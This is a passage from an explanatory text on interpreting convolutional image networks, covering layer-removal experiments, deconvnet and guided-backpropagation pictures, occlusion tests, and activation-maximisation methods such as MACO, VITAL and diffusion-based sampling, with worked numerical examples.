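Zeiler and Fergus tested how much depth matters on ImageNet by removing layers from their copy of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network. They trained each reduced network from scratch so the remaining layers could adapt. They also changed the width of layers 6 and 7, the two fully connected layers.

| Network | Training top-1 error | Validation top-1 error | Validation top-5 error |
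|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 35.1% | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Without layers 3 and 4 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 22.1% |
| Without layer 7 | 27.4% | 40.0% | 18.4% |
| Without layers 6 and 7 | 27.4% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.1% | 71.3% | 50.1% |
| Layers 6 and 7 with 2,048 units each | 40.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Layers 6 and 7 with 8,192 units each | 26.8% | 40.0% | 18.1% |

Removing either pair of layers raised the top-5 error by about four points. Removing both pairs raised it to 50.1%, compared with the 26% or so expected if the effects simply added up. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that a minimum overall depth matters more than any particular section.

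Removing layers 6 and 7 makes the network much smaller as well as shallower, because those layers contain most of its weights. The narrower version in the table has less than half the weights of the full network and does almost as well, which suggests that the smaller size isn't the main problem. But none of the tests compares networks of different depths with the same number of weights.

Layers 6 and 7 were also the only ones with dropout. Without these layers, the network fitted its training images better but did worse on new ones, which suggests that it overfitted. Removing layers 3 and 4 also narrows the receptive field of the last convolutional layer by 64 pixels. The smallest network got 71% of its training images wrong, so overfitting doesn't explain its poor performance. It may have had too few stages, too few weights or too small a receptive field, and the table doesn't show which.

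Residual networks gave a very different result. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie deleted single blocks from trained networks without retraining them. In a 110-layer network, deleting almost any one block hardly changed the error. When they deleted a layer from a VGG network, which has no residual connections, its performance fell to roughly that of random guessing.

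The difference follows from the formula x + F(x). With two blocks, the output is

x + F<sub>1</sub>(x) + F<sub>2</sub>(x + F<sub>1</sub>(x))

and deleting the first block leaves x + F<sub>2</sub>(x). The second block still receives most of its usual input, whereas a layer in a VGG network receives only what the previous layer computes. Each block also doubles the number of routes through the network, because a signal can pass through the block or around it. The 110-layer network has 54 blocks, and the average route passes through only 27 of them. Veit and colleagues found that most of the gradient during training came from routes between 10 and 34 layers long.

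One block out of 54 is a small loss, and the error rose steadily as Veit and colleagues deleted more, so depth is still useful. But the result weakens the idea that every layer adds a new level to the hierarchy. Klaus Greff, Rupesh Srivastava and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 2017 that successive residual blocks often refine the same features instead of computing more abstract ones. If so, pictures from two neighbouring blocks may show slightly different versions of one feature, and a network with 110 layers may have far fewer than 110 levels.

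## How does a deconvnet trace a unit's response back to pixels?

First-layer filters are the easiest part of a convolutional network to picture, because they work directly on pixels. Each first-layer filter in Krizhevsky and colleagues' network measures 11 × 11 × 3, so it has a red, a green and a blue weight at every position. Rescaling these weights to the range of pixel brightness turns the filter into a small colour image. Some of the 96 filters were stripes of various widths and directions, and others were blobs of colour. In every training run, the filters on one of the network's two processors were mostly colourless and those on the other mostly coloured.

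This doesn't work in the second layer, where each filter measures 5 × 5 × 48. Each position has 48 weights, one per input channel, but a screen has only three colours. We could show each filter as 48 grey grids, but the layer's 256 filters would need 12,288 of them, and a grid means little unless we know what its input channel responds to.

Multiplying the layers together would give weights on the pixels but would leave out the nonlinear steps. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) warn in *Visualizing Weights* that this can be misleading. For example, without its ReLUs, the earlier two-way edge detector relu(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) + relu(x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>) gives both pixels a weight of zero because the two terms cancel. Voss and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in a trained network, in units that detect boundaries between fine and coarse patterns.

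Dataset examples show what excites a unit without requiring anyone to inspect the weights. Many images are run through the network, and the patches that excite the unit most are displayed. This works at any layer, but a fifth-layer patch in Zeiler and Fergus's network can be 139 pixels wide and contain a lot that the unit doesn't respond to. The top patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common. Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvnet, short for deconvolutional network, to find which part of each patch had excited the channel, and the resulting pictures showed the grass in the background.

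### Following one activation back to the image

Zeiler and colleagues had introduced deconvnets earlier as a way to learn features without labels. Here the deconvnet learns nothing and reuses the filters of a trained network. It first runs an image forward through the network and records which position in each pooling window held the largest value. These records are called switches. It then sets every activation in the chosen layer to zero except one, and works backwards in three steps:

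1. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros elsewhere in the window.
2. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
3. Filter: apply the transposed filters, which means adding a copy of each filter to the layer below at every active position, multiplied by the value there.

The deconvnet repeats these steps for each layer until it reaches the pixels.

Take an image of a short bright bar, the vertical-edge filter from the earlier example (with −1, 0, 1 in every row) and a single 2-by-2 pooling window:

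```
image (4 x 4)         responses (2 x 2)    pooled value
10  10  10  10        160    0             240
10  10  90  10        240    0             (switch: lower left)
10  10  90  10
10  10  90  10

unpooled (2 x 2)      picture (4 x 4)
  0    0                 0    0    0    0
240    0              -240    0  240    0
                      -240    0  240    0
                      -240    0  240    0
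```

Unpooling puts the 240 back in the lower left, and rectifying leaves it unchanged. The last step multiplies the filter by 240 and adds the result there. If zero appears as mid-grey, the picture shows a dark line to the left of a bright one. This is the filter's pattern, placed where it matched the image.

If the bar moves up by one pixel, the pooled value is still 240, but the switch changes to the upper left and the picture moves up too. The pooled value doesn't contain the bar's exact position, so the deconvnet gets it from the switch. In higher layers, the deconvnet adds up many filter copies at positions set by one image's switches, so the result looks like a small piece of that image.

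### Why each channel has nine pictures

Zeiler and Fergus show the nine strongest activations for each channel from the ImageNet validation images, projecting each one back to pixels separately. A single picture can't show which changes a unit tolerates. If all nine pictures show dogs' faces in different poses, the channel probably tolerates changes in pose. An earlier approach, which synthesises an image to excite a unit, gave no information about such tolerance.

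Zeiler and Fergus print the original patches next to the projections, so a reader can compare what was in each patch with what the deconvnet kept. They chose the channels for layers 2 to 5 at random, which makes it less likely that they selected only the clearest examples. But each projection traces only one activation, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't show the joint activity of a layer.

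### How close is this to backpropagation?

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that a deconvnet does almost the same calculation as backpropagation. Backpropagation computes how much the chosen unit's response would change if each pixel changed slightly. At a convolutional layer, the gradient passes back through the same transposed filters that the deconvnet uses. At a max pooling layer, it passes back only to the position of the largest value, which the deconvnet's switch records.

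In the bar example, brightening any of the three bright pixels by 1 raises the pooled value by 1, and brightening any of the three pixels two columns to their left lowers it by 1. These changes give the gradient of the pooled value with respect to the pixels, and the deconvnet's picture is exactly 240 times this gradient.

The two methods treat ReLU differently. Let x be the number that entered a ReLU on the way forward, and R the signal that reaches it on the way back. Backpropagation blocks R if x was negative. The deconvnet ignores x and blocks R if R itself is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed a third rule, guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal in both cases. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives all three rules in one notation, where 1[x > 0] is 1 if x is positive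 and 0 otherwise:

| | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1[x > 0] × R | relu(R) | relu(1[x > 0] × R) |
| x = 3, R = 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 3, R = −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| x = −2, R = 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| x = −2, R = −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the lower unit is active and reduces the response of the unit we want to picture. Of the three methods, only the gradient includes patterns that suppress a unit. In the third row, the lower unit is inactive and contributes nothing to the response, but the deconvnet still includes its pattern.

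Zeiler and Fergus also tried blocking signals according to x, as backpropagation does, but found the pictures much less clear. Unlike the gradient, however, their own rule does not compute the unit's true sensitivity to each pixel. The gradient also has a wider range of uses. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, computed the gradient of the final class scores to find the pixels that most affect a given class, and called the result a saliency map.

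### Redesigning the first layer

Zeiler and Fergus used their pictures to look for faults in Krizhevsky and colleagues' architecture. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The deconvnet pictures of the second layer also showed false patterns caused by aliasing, which occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a fine pattern.

The first layer had a stride of 4, so it sampled the image every four pixels. If stripes repeat every five pixels, samples at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 fall at positions 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 within the cycle. The samples repeat only every 20 pixels, just as they would for much wider stripes. Avoiding this error requires more than two samples per cycle. A stride of 4 therefore avoids it only for patterns that repeat over more than eight pixels. Reducing the stride to 2 lowers that limit to four pixels.

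Zeiler and Fergus reduced the stride to 2 and the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The new filters were more distinctive, and the false patterns disappeared from the second-layer pictures. They also noticed that a few first-layer filters came to dominate during training, so they scaled down any filter whose weights grew too large.

Top-5 error on the 50,000 validation images fell from 18.1% for the copy of the original network to 16.5% for the new one, or about 800 fewer errors. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first layer, because the new network also had more connections in layers 3 to 5. Halving the stride in both directions also gives the first layer about four times as many positions, so later layers have more detail to use.

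The improvement shows that the pictures were useful for finding faults. It is weaker evidence that the deconvnet pictures of later layers are accurate, because the gap in the first layer was visible in the weights themselves and an engineer could have predicted the aliasing from the stride.

### How much of the picture comes from the photograph?

The switches come from one image, so a deconvnet picture depends on that image as well as on the unit. When Zeiler and Fergus followed the strongest activation of each channel during training, the pictures sometimes changed suddenly because a different image now produced the strongest activation.

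Springenberg and colleagues tested the deconvnet without switches, using a network with no pooling layers. The method still gave clear patterns for the first three layers, but not sharp, recognisable structure for higher ones. They argue that higher units respond to many different images, so no single picture can represent them unless the method starts from a particular image. Guided backpropagation worked without switches, but it gets similar information from the record of which ReLUs were active.

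In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much the pictures depend on which unit is traced. They ran one image through AlexNet and kept the resulting switches and ReLU records fixed. Then they started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely changed, especially in the deepest layers, whether they used the deconvnet, guided backpropagation or the gradient.

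The area each picture covered was also uninformative, because it followed from the unit's receptive field and was similar when the filters had random weights.

To measure how much information the switches carry, they also trained networks to reconstruct an image from AlexNet's output plus the switches, the ReLU records, or both. The error was 36% lower with the switches than with the ReLU records alone, and 46% lower with both. Neither the switches nor the ReLU records include the strength of any activation, but together they show where edges are and which side is brighter.

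Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain how these methods can redraw an image even with random filters. Suppose a patch has two pixels and a layer has four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). For the patch (1, 0), only the first two filters respond positively, and their sum is (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. For the patch (0, 1), the first and third respond, and their sum is (0, 2). Knowing which filters responded is enough to recover the patch, although none of them was trained on it.

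The filters add up in this way only if the signals from above are positive, which rectifying on the way back ensures. With the plain gradient, the first two filters might get weights of 1 and −1, which would turn (1, 0) into (0, 2). Nie and colleagues prove that in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image, whichever output it starts from.

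A deconvnet without pooling produces only noise in such a network, because it ignores which filters responded. Max pooling restores most of that information. The largest value in a window is usually positive, so the switches mostly point to filters that responded.

Nie and colleagues also tested a trained 16-layer VGG network. On 10,000 ImageNet images, they made pictures for two randomly chosen classes and measured how much the two pictures differed. The difference was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient picture a lot but had little effect on the other two.

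Training still affects the pictures, because the trained convolutional layers filter out some parts of the image, such as patches without edges, so the pictures recover only part of it. But when Nie and colleagues gave the later, fully connected layers random weights, the guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same. The pictures therefore reflect what the convolutional layers pass on in general, and give little information about a particular class.

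*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reached a similar result by randomising a model's weights and, separately, its training labels. The gradient passed these tests, but guided backpropagation failed. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) makes the more modest claim that such pictures represent the input information used in a decision, but don't score how important each input is. They could therefore be useful for seeing what reaches the later layers, but not for telling one late unit from another.

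The criticism is weaker for early layers. In the first layer, a deconvnet picture is always a copy of the unit's own filter, so it depends on the unit. This dependence weakens with depth, and the pictures that seem to show whole objects come from the deeper layers. The nine images shown for a deeper unit still give some information about it, because Zeiler and Fergus chose images that excite it strongly, but they would give that information without a deconvnet.

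### What the occlusion test adds

Zeiler and Fergus checked their deconvnet pictures with a test that needs no backward pass. They covered one part of a photograph at a time with a grey square and ran each altered image through the network. For every position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activity of the fifth-layer channel that had responded most strongly to the original photograph.

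In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the channel's picture showed the dog's face. Covering the face with a square reduced both the channel's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". If the square covered the face but not the ball, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball".

Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the picture shows the structure that excites the channel, and that this validates their other pictures. They changed the region and measured the channel's response, so the test gives direct evidence that the response depends on that region. It also answers part of the criticism, because a picture that merely copied the photograph would give no reason to expect the response to drop at one place rather than another.

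But the test checks only the location. A square that covers a whole face can't show whether the channel responds to the eyes, the fur or the outline, but the deconvnet picture appears to show such details. Zeiler and Fergus also report results for only three photographs, with one channel for each. They didn't check whether the pictures of other channels would have looked the same, which is the problem Mahendran and Vedaldi found.

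The grey square can cause problems because it adds edges and makes the image unlike the network's training images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists occlusion among the methods that can give implausible explanations for this reason.

The other two photographs show that the channel with the strongest response doesn't always determine the network's prediction. In a picture of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct label, "car wheel", depended most on the wheel. In a picture of an Afghan hound with people, the strongest channel responded to the faces, while the probability of the correct label depended on the dog.

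## How is an image synthesised to excite a chosen unit?

Activation maximisation can synthesise an image without a photograph. It usually starts from random pixels and adjusts them until the chosen unit responds strongly, so anything recognisable in the result comes from the network or from the limits people place on the search. A deconvnet picture starts from a photograph, and much of that photograph may remain in the result.

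If f(x) is the unit's response to an image x, the method looks for

x* = arg max<sub>x</sub> [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

where "arg max" means the image that makes the expression in brackets largest. R(x) is a penalty for some unwanted property, such as extreme pixel values, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search works by gradient ascent:

1. Fill x with random noise.
2. Run x through the network and compute f(x) − λR(x).
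3. Use backpropagation to find how much this value would rise if each pixel increased slightly.
4. Multiply these gradients by a small step size and add them to the pixels.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the value no longer rises much or after a set number of steps.

Training a network uses the same calculation, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

For a first-layer unit, we can calculate the best image directly. The unit's response is a weighted sum, f(x) = w · x. If R(x) is the squared length of x, the gradient of f(x) − λR(x) is w − 2λx, which is zero when x = w/(2λ). The best image is therefore the filter scaled by 1/(2λ). Without the penalty there would be no best image, because doubling x would double the response.

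In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method and solved this problem by rescaling x to a fixed length after every step. They used small networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images. For each unit they tried nine random starting images, and most led to roughly the same pattern, even in the third layer. With patches 20 pixels wide, the search no longer settled on a single pattern. They suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

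### What can the search maximise?

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list several targets:

| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| One position in a channel | The response at that position |
| A channel | The responses at all its positions |
| A whole layer | The squared responses of all its channels at all positions |
| A class | The class score or the class probability |

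Maximising a unit at a single position gives a picture no larger than the unit's receptive field. Maximising a whole channel rewards the same pattern at every position, so the picture often fills up with copies of it. Pictures made for a class can also repeat a pattern. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, found that the picture for "ladybug" in MobileNet contained several ladybirds. Maximising a whole layer, known as DeepDream, exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to.

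To synthesise an image for a class, maximising the class's score usually works better than maximising its probability. Suppose there are two classes, with scores of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". The probability of "dog" is e²/(e² + e⁰) = 88%. Lowering the cat score to −3 raises this to 99%, although the image has become no more like a dog. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximised the score for ImageNet classes, with a penalty on the squared length of the image. They also tried maximising the probability, but the pictures were less clear.

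### Why does the search produce noise?

Without further limits, gradient ascent on a deep network mostly produces noise and fine, repetitive patterns that excite the unit strongly but don't resemble anything in a photograph. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to change a network's answer, such as the panda image that a network labelled a busby.

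The stride seems to be part of the cause. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1–3, then 3–5, then 5–7. Pixels 3 and 5 each affect two responses, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 affect only one. If the filter's weights are all 1 and every response counts equally, the gradient for pixels 2 to 6 is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions this becomes a checkerboard, and each step of the search adds some of it to the image.

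In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause of the noise. In natural images, coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones. In the first layers they measured, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average response of 90, and the five for the finest had an average of 5.4. For both kinds to have the same influence on a second-layer unit, the weights on the fine ones would have to be about 17 times as large. Strengthening a fine pattern by a given amount would then raise the unit's response about 17 times as much as strengthening a coarse one, so the gradient would be larger for fine patterns. Olah and colleagues say that the noise is not fully understood.

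### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

The most direct remedy is to suppress fine detail. R(x) can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or the program can blur the image slightly every few steps. Both methods remove noise, but they also weaken real edges, so the image for a unit that responds to sharp outlines may be soft and misleading.

Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with three other operations. One shrinks all pixel values a little at each step, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating. The other two set pixels to zero if they are faint or contribute little to the response, so the background stays empty. The researchers generated pictures with 300 random combinations of settings for these operations and picked four that gave recognisable results in different styles. For example, some of their gorilla pictures have fine detail and others only sparse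 outlines. They could guess a unit's class from its pictures in nearly every case. But they had chosen the settings partly because the results were recognisable, so this is weak evidence that the network stores such clear images.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can keep growing. A one-pixel shift changes every pixel in a pattern of one-pixel stripes, but only one pixel in eight if the stripes are eight pixels wide. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps for each picture, and at every step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Such small changes suppress noise very effectively, but they also make it harder to synthesise an image for a unit that does depend on exact pixel positions.

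### Optimising waves instead of pixels

An image can also be written as a sum of waves of different widths and directions, using the Fourier transform. The search can then adjust the strength of each wave instead of the brightness of each pixel. Olah and colleagues scale the waves so that the wider ones, which are stronger in natural images, change faster.

Two pixels are enough to show the effect. Let s be the coarse part, which both pixels share, and d the fine part, which makes them differ:

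x<sub>1</sub> = s + d/4 and x<sub>2</sub> = s − d/4

Suppose the gradient of the unit's response is 3 for x<sub>1</sub> and −1 for x<sub>2</sub>. With a step size of 1, an ordinary step changes the pixels by (3, −1), which makes them very different. The gradient for s is 3 − 1 = 2, and for d it is 3/4 + 1/4 = 1. A step in s and d therefore changes the pixels by (2 + 1/4, 2 − 1/4) = (2.25, 1.75), which mostly brightens both.

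Unlike a penalty, this method doesn't lower any image's score, so fine patterns can still appear if the gradient keeps pushing towards them. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether it only speeds up the search or also changes which images the search finds. They treat colour in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together.

The method does not work well on larger, more recent networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer and found that the resulting images had far more energy at high spatial frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

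MACO treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. It sets every magnitude to its average over natural images and optimises only the phases. This choice relies on experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from phase. Because the magnitudes are fixed, the search can rearrange fine detail but cannot change the total amount, so MACO needs no penalty term.

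Fel and colleagues made pictures of 500 ImageNet classes from the vision transformer and tested them on six other networks. Those networks recognised 48% to 84% of the MACO pictures, compared with 25% to 62% of the earlier Fourier pictures. The pictures therefore contain patterns that several networks associate with the class, not just quirks of one network.

More natural pictures excite the target less, though. In a test on another transformer, removing MACO's random crops and added noise raised the class score from 5.05 to 11.7 but moved the pictures further from real photographs of the class. Fel and colleagues point out that a network may depend on a pattern with an unnatural mix of waves, which MACO can't reproduce.

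Some failures come from the choice of target. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to picture the six units that contributed most to a prediction. ResNet-50 assigned 92% of these pictures to the intended class, but a vision transformer assigned only 11%. When they replaced the transformer's units with features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a few directions from a large learned set, the transformer's figure rose to 99%.

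### Using a model of real images

A stronger remedy is to search only among images that a trained generator can produce. The generator G turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image, and the program looks for

z* = arg max<sub>z</sub> f(G(z))

According to Olah and colleagues, learned models of images give the most photorealistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. For example, if a unit responds only to fur, a generator trained on photographs of whole animals will probably add eyes, legs and a lawn, which don't affect the unit.

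*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses no generator. It adjusts the picture until its activations have a similar distribution to those of selected real images, rather than maximising the response. The selected images are random photographs of the class when the target is a class, and the image patches that excite the unit most when the target is a unit inside the network.

Suppose a channel responds to the current picture with 0, 9, 2 and 7 at four positions, and its typical responses to the real images, sorted by size, are 0, 1, 3 and 8. VITAL pairs the two sets by rank, largest with largest, so the targets for the four positions are 0, 8, 1 and 3. The biggest correction is from 7 to 3, because real images produce one strong response in this channel and the picture produces two. The method discourages repeated patterns in this way, but it does not specify where the strong response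 should be.

This matching alone would also copy irrelevant background. If a unit detects birds' beaks, many of its reference patches may contain grass, which excites other channels. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the chosen unit, so that grass has little influence on the match.

The methods were compared on ResNet-50 by testing how often two networks named the intended class of a picture. The networks were ResNet-50 itself and CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text.

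| Pictures | Recognised by ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | Not reported | 69.1% |

MACO does much worse here than in the tests by Fel and colleagues, where other networks recognised 82% to 97% of the pictures it made from a similar network. The two groups used different networks and image sizes, so these percentages seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

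VITAL's pictures are easier to recognise, but the method also receives photographs of the class as input. If a picture is built to match the features of pineapple photographs, CLIP should classify it as a pineapple. That result doesn't show which of those features the network's class score depends on, although the relevance weighting is meant to help with this. Görgün and colleagues themselves raise the same problem with generators, whose contribution is hard to separate from the network's.

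### When one picture hides another

Even a perfect search can mislead if a unit responds to several different things. Consider an image with two pixels, neither of them negative, and a length of at most 1. The unit is

f(x) = max(3x<sub>1</sub>, 2x<sub>2</sub>)

The best image is (1, 0), with a response of 3. The image (0, 1) gives a response of 2, and no small change to it within the length limit increases the response, so it is a second preferred input. But activation maximisation returns only (1, 0), and someone looking at the result would conclude that the unit ignores the second pixel.

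Starting from different images can help find the second pattern. Where 2x<sub>2</sub> is larger than 3x<sub>1</sub>, which is true for about 37% of the directions in which x can point, the gradient is (0, 2), so the search moves towards (0, 1). But if we keep only the image with the highest response, as Erhan and colleagues did with their nine attempts, we discard the second pattern.

Olah and colleagues instead optimise several pictures together and add a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For two pictures x<sub>a</sub> and x<sub>b</sub>, a simple version is

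f(x<sub>a</sub>) + f(x<sub>b</sub>) − μ × similarity(x<sub>a</sub>, x<sub>b</sub>)

where the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the pictures. With μ = 2, two copies of (1, 0) score 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 3 + 2 − 0 = 5, the highest possible, so both patterns appear.

For real images, Olah and colleagues compare tables of which channels tend to respond at the same positions. Moving an object across the image barely changes its table, so shifting the same pattern doesn't satisfy the diversity term.

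One unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, because the single picture synthesised for it contained eyes and downward curves. When the diversity term was used to synthesise several pictures, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mainly detected fur. The dataset examples supported this, and included a spoon similar to fur in colour and texture. Another unit's pictures contained cats, foxes and cars.

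The diversity term can also create false patterns. For a unit that uses only the first pixel, f(x) = 3x<sub>1</sub>, and a weight of μ = 4, two copies of (1, 0) score 2, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) together score 3. The higher-scoring pair therefore includes a picture, (0, 1), that the unit doesn't respond to. Olah and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice, when unrelated details such as eyes appeared in some of their pictures.

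### Sampling instead of maximising

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a single best image is the wrong thing to look for. They describe a unit by a whole distribution of images,

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is the unit's response, and β sets how strongly the response counts. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0, the samples are natural images. As β grows, images that excite the unit become more common. Zhou and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions with a given average response, this one is closest to the distribution of natural images in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

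In the two-pixel example, suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common in nature and we compare only these two. With β = 1, their weights are e³ and e², so (0, 1) makes up 27% of the samples. With β = 3 it makes up only 5%, and as β grows further it disappears, as it does in ordinary maximisation. The share also depends on the prior p. If (0, 1) is ten times as common in nature as (1, 0), it makes up 79% of the samples at β = 1.

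The image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(−λR(x)) × exp(s(x)). The penalty R(x) therefore acts as a rough model of natural images, for example one in which smooth images are common. The most probable image can still be very unlike a typical sample from this distribution.

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues had already tried sampling images from a generative network with one unit fixed at 1. These samples looked like training examples, while images optimised to maximise a unit's activation looked more like parts of images.

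Zhou and colleagues generate images with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. At each denoising step, the program predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the chosen unit's response to that prediction, and adjusts the current image along the gradient to increase the response. They tested this on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a recent vision model, using features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder.

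For one feature, samples with a weak response contained green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. Samples with a strong response consistently contained a tennis ball, and their surroundings varied more. Maximisation would probably show only the ball, although the feature also responds more weakly to the court.

Zhou and colleagues compared their method on 100 random features with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which steers an image generator through its text prompt. They adjusted all three methods to reach similar responses. On QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, their method scored 0.58, against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On a second measure, NRQM, it scored 6.78, barely above DiffExplainer's 6.75. Four human raters also found its images clearer than those from either of the other methods.

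But we would expect a diffusion model to give better image quality whatever the feature encodes. A control experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports this suspicion. They replaced the ImageNet model with one trained only on photographs of faces, which is hardly suitable for picturing 100 random features. The QualiCLIP score fell to 0.48 but was still above MACO's, and the NRQM score barely changed, at 6.74.

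Every method requires choosing how strongly to favour natural images. With a weak prior, the search finds unnatural patterns that excite the unit but may never occur in a photograph. A strong prior may add content that the unit doesn't encode, or leave out unnatural patterns that it does. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may hide such patterns, and their sampling takes more time and memory than MACO. Their distribution makes the choice explicit, since anyone can change p or β and see which parts of the pictures change.

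## What do early and late layers respond to?

Researchers largely agree on what units respond to in the first layer, where the weights form small images. Descriptions of the later layers depend on the methods covered in the previous two sections and on the words people choose to describe the resulting pictures.

### Edges and colours in the first layer

Networks trained on photographs nearly always learn two kinds of first-layer filter. One kind detects stripes or edges at a particular angle, and the other detects a contrast between two colours, such as blue next to yellow. The stripe filters resemble Gabor filters, which multiply a wave by a bell curve so that the wave fades out towards the rim. Along a single row of pixels, a Gabor filter can have the weights

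w(x) = exp(−x²/2σ²) × sin(2πx/λ)

where σ sets the width of the bell and λ is the length of the wave. Take σ = 1 and λ = 4. At the positions −2 to 2, the bell has the values 0.14, 0.61, 1, 0.61 and 0.14, and the wave has the values 0, −1, 0, 1 and 0. Their product is 0, −0.61, 0, 0.61, 0. Apart from the factor of 0.61, this is the brightness difference d<sub>x</sub> that SIFT and HOG compute, so designers had already chosen a small Gabor filter by hand. Training adds many other widths, as well as the colour contrasts, which HOG doesn't measure because it takes each gradient within one colour channel.

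Neuroscientists use Gabor functions to describe simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to an edge at one angle and position. The second layer of InceptionV1, a 22-layer network from 2014 also known as GoogLeNet, has units much like complex cells, the neurons that gave Lowe an idea for SIFT. The network's first-layer Gabor filters mostly come in pairs with opposite signs. A second-layer unit with positive weights on both filters of a pair responds to an edge whichever side is darker, like the sum of two ReLUs in the earlier two-pixel example.

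Beaglehole and colleagues obtained edge detectors without backpropagation, so much of this likeness between networks and brains may come from the photographs, in which edges are common and informative. The likeness doesn't show that the two learn in the same way.

### Layers 2 to 5 of Zeiler and Fergus's network

The best-known description of the later layers comes from Zeiler and Fergus, who based it on their deconvnet pictures, nine for each channel.

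| Layer | Receptive field (pixels) | What the pictures show | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | Corners and other combinations of edges and colours | |
| 3 | 75 | Textures | Mesh patterns, text |
| 4 | 107 | Varied patterns, more specific to certain classes | Dogs' faces, birds' legs |
| 5 | 139 | Whole objects in varied poses | Keyboards, dogs |

The nine pictures for a channel also differ more from one another in higher layers, which Zeiler and Fergus take as a sign of greater invariance. In layer 4, the pictures exaggerate details that help identify a class, such as dogs' eyes and noses.

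The descriptions of layers 2 and 3 are better supported than those of layers 4 and 5. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that deconvnet pictures of deep layers change little when the backward pass starts from a different unit, so the dogs in the layer 5 pictures come largely from the photographs. The remaining evidence is that, out of 50,000 validation images, the nine that excited one channel most strongly were all photographs of dogs. This is good evidence that the channel is related to dogs, but it doesn't show whether the channel responds only to a whole dog or also to just some fur and a nose.

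### The sequence in InceptionV1

*Feature Visualization* used synthesised images and found a similar order in a different network. Its opening figure, which Koop (2021) reproduces in a set of lecture slides, divides InceptionV1 into five stages:

| Stage | Layers of InceptionV1 |
|---|---|
| Edges | conv2d0 (the first layer) |
| Textures | 3a |
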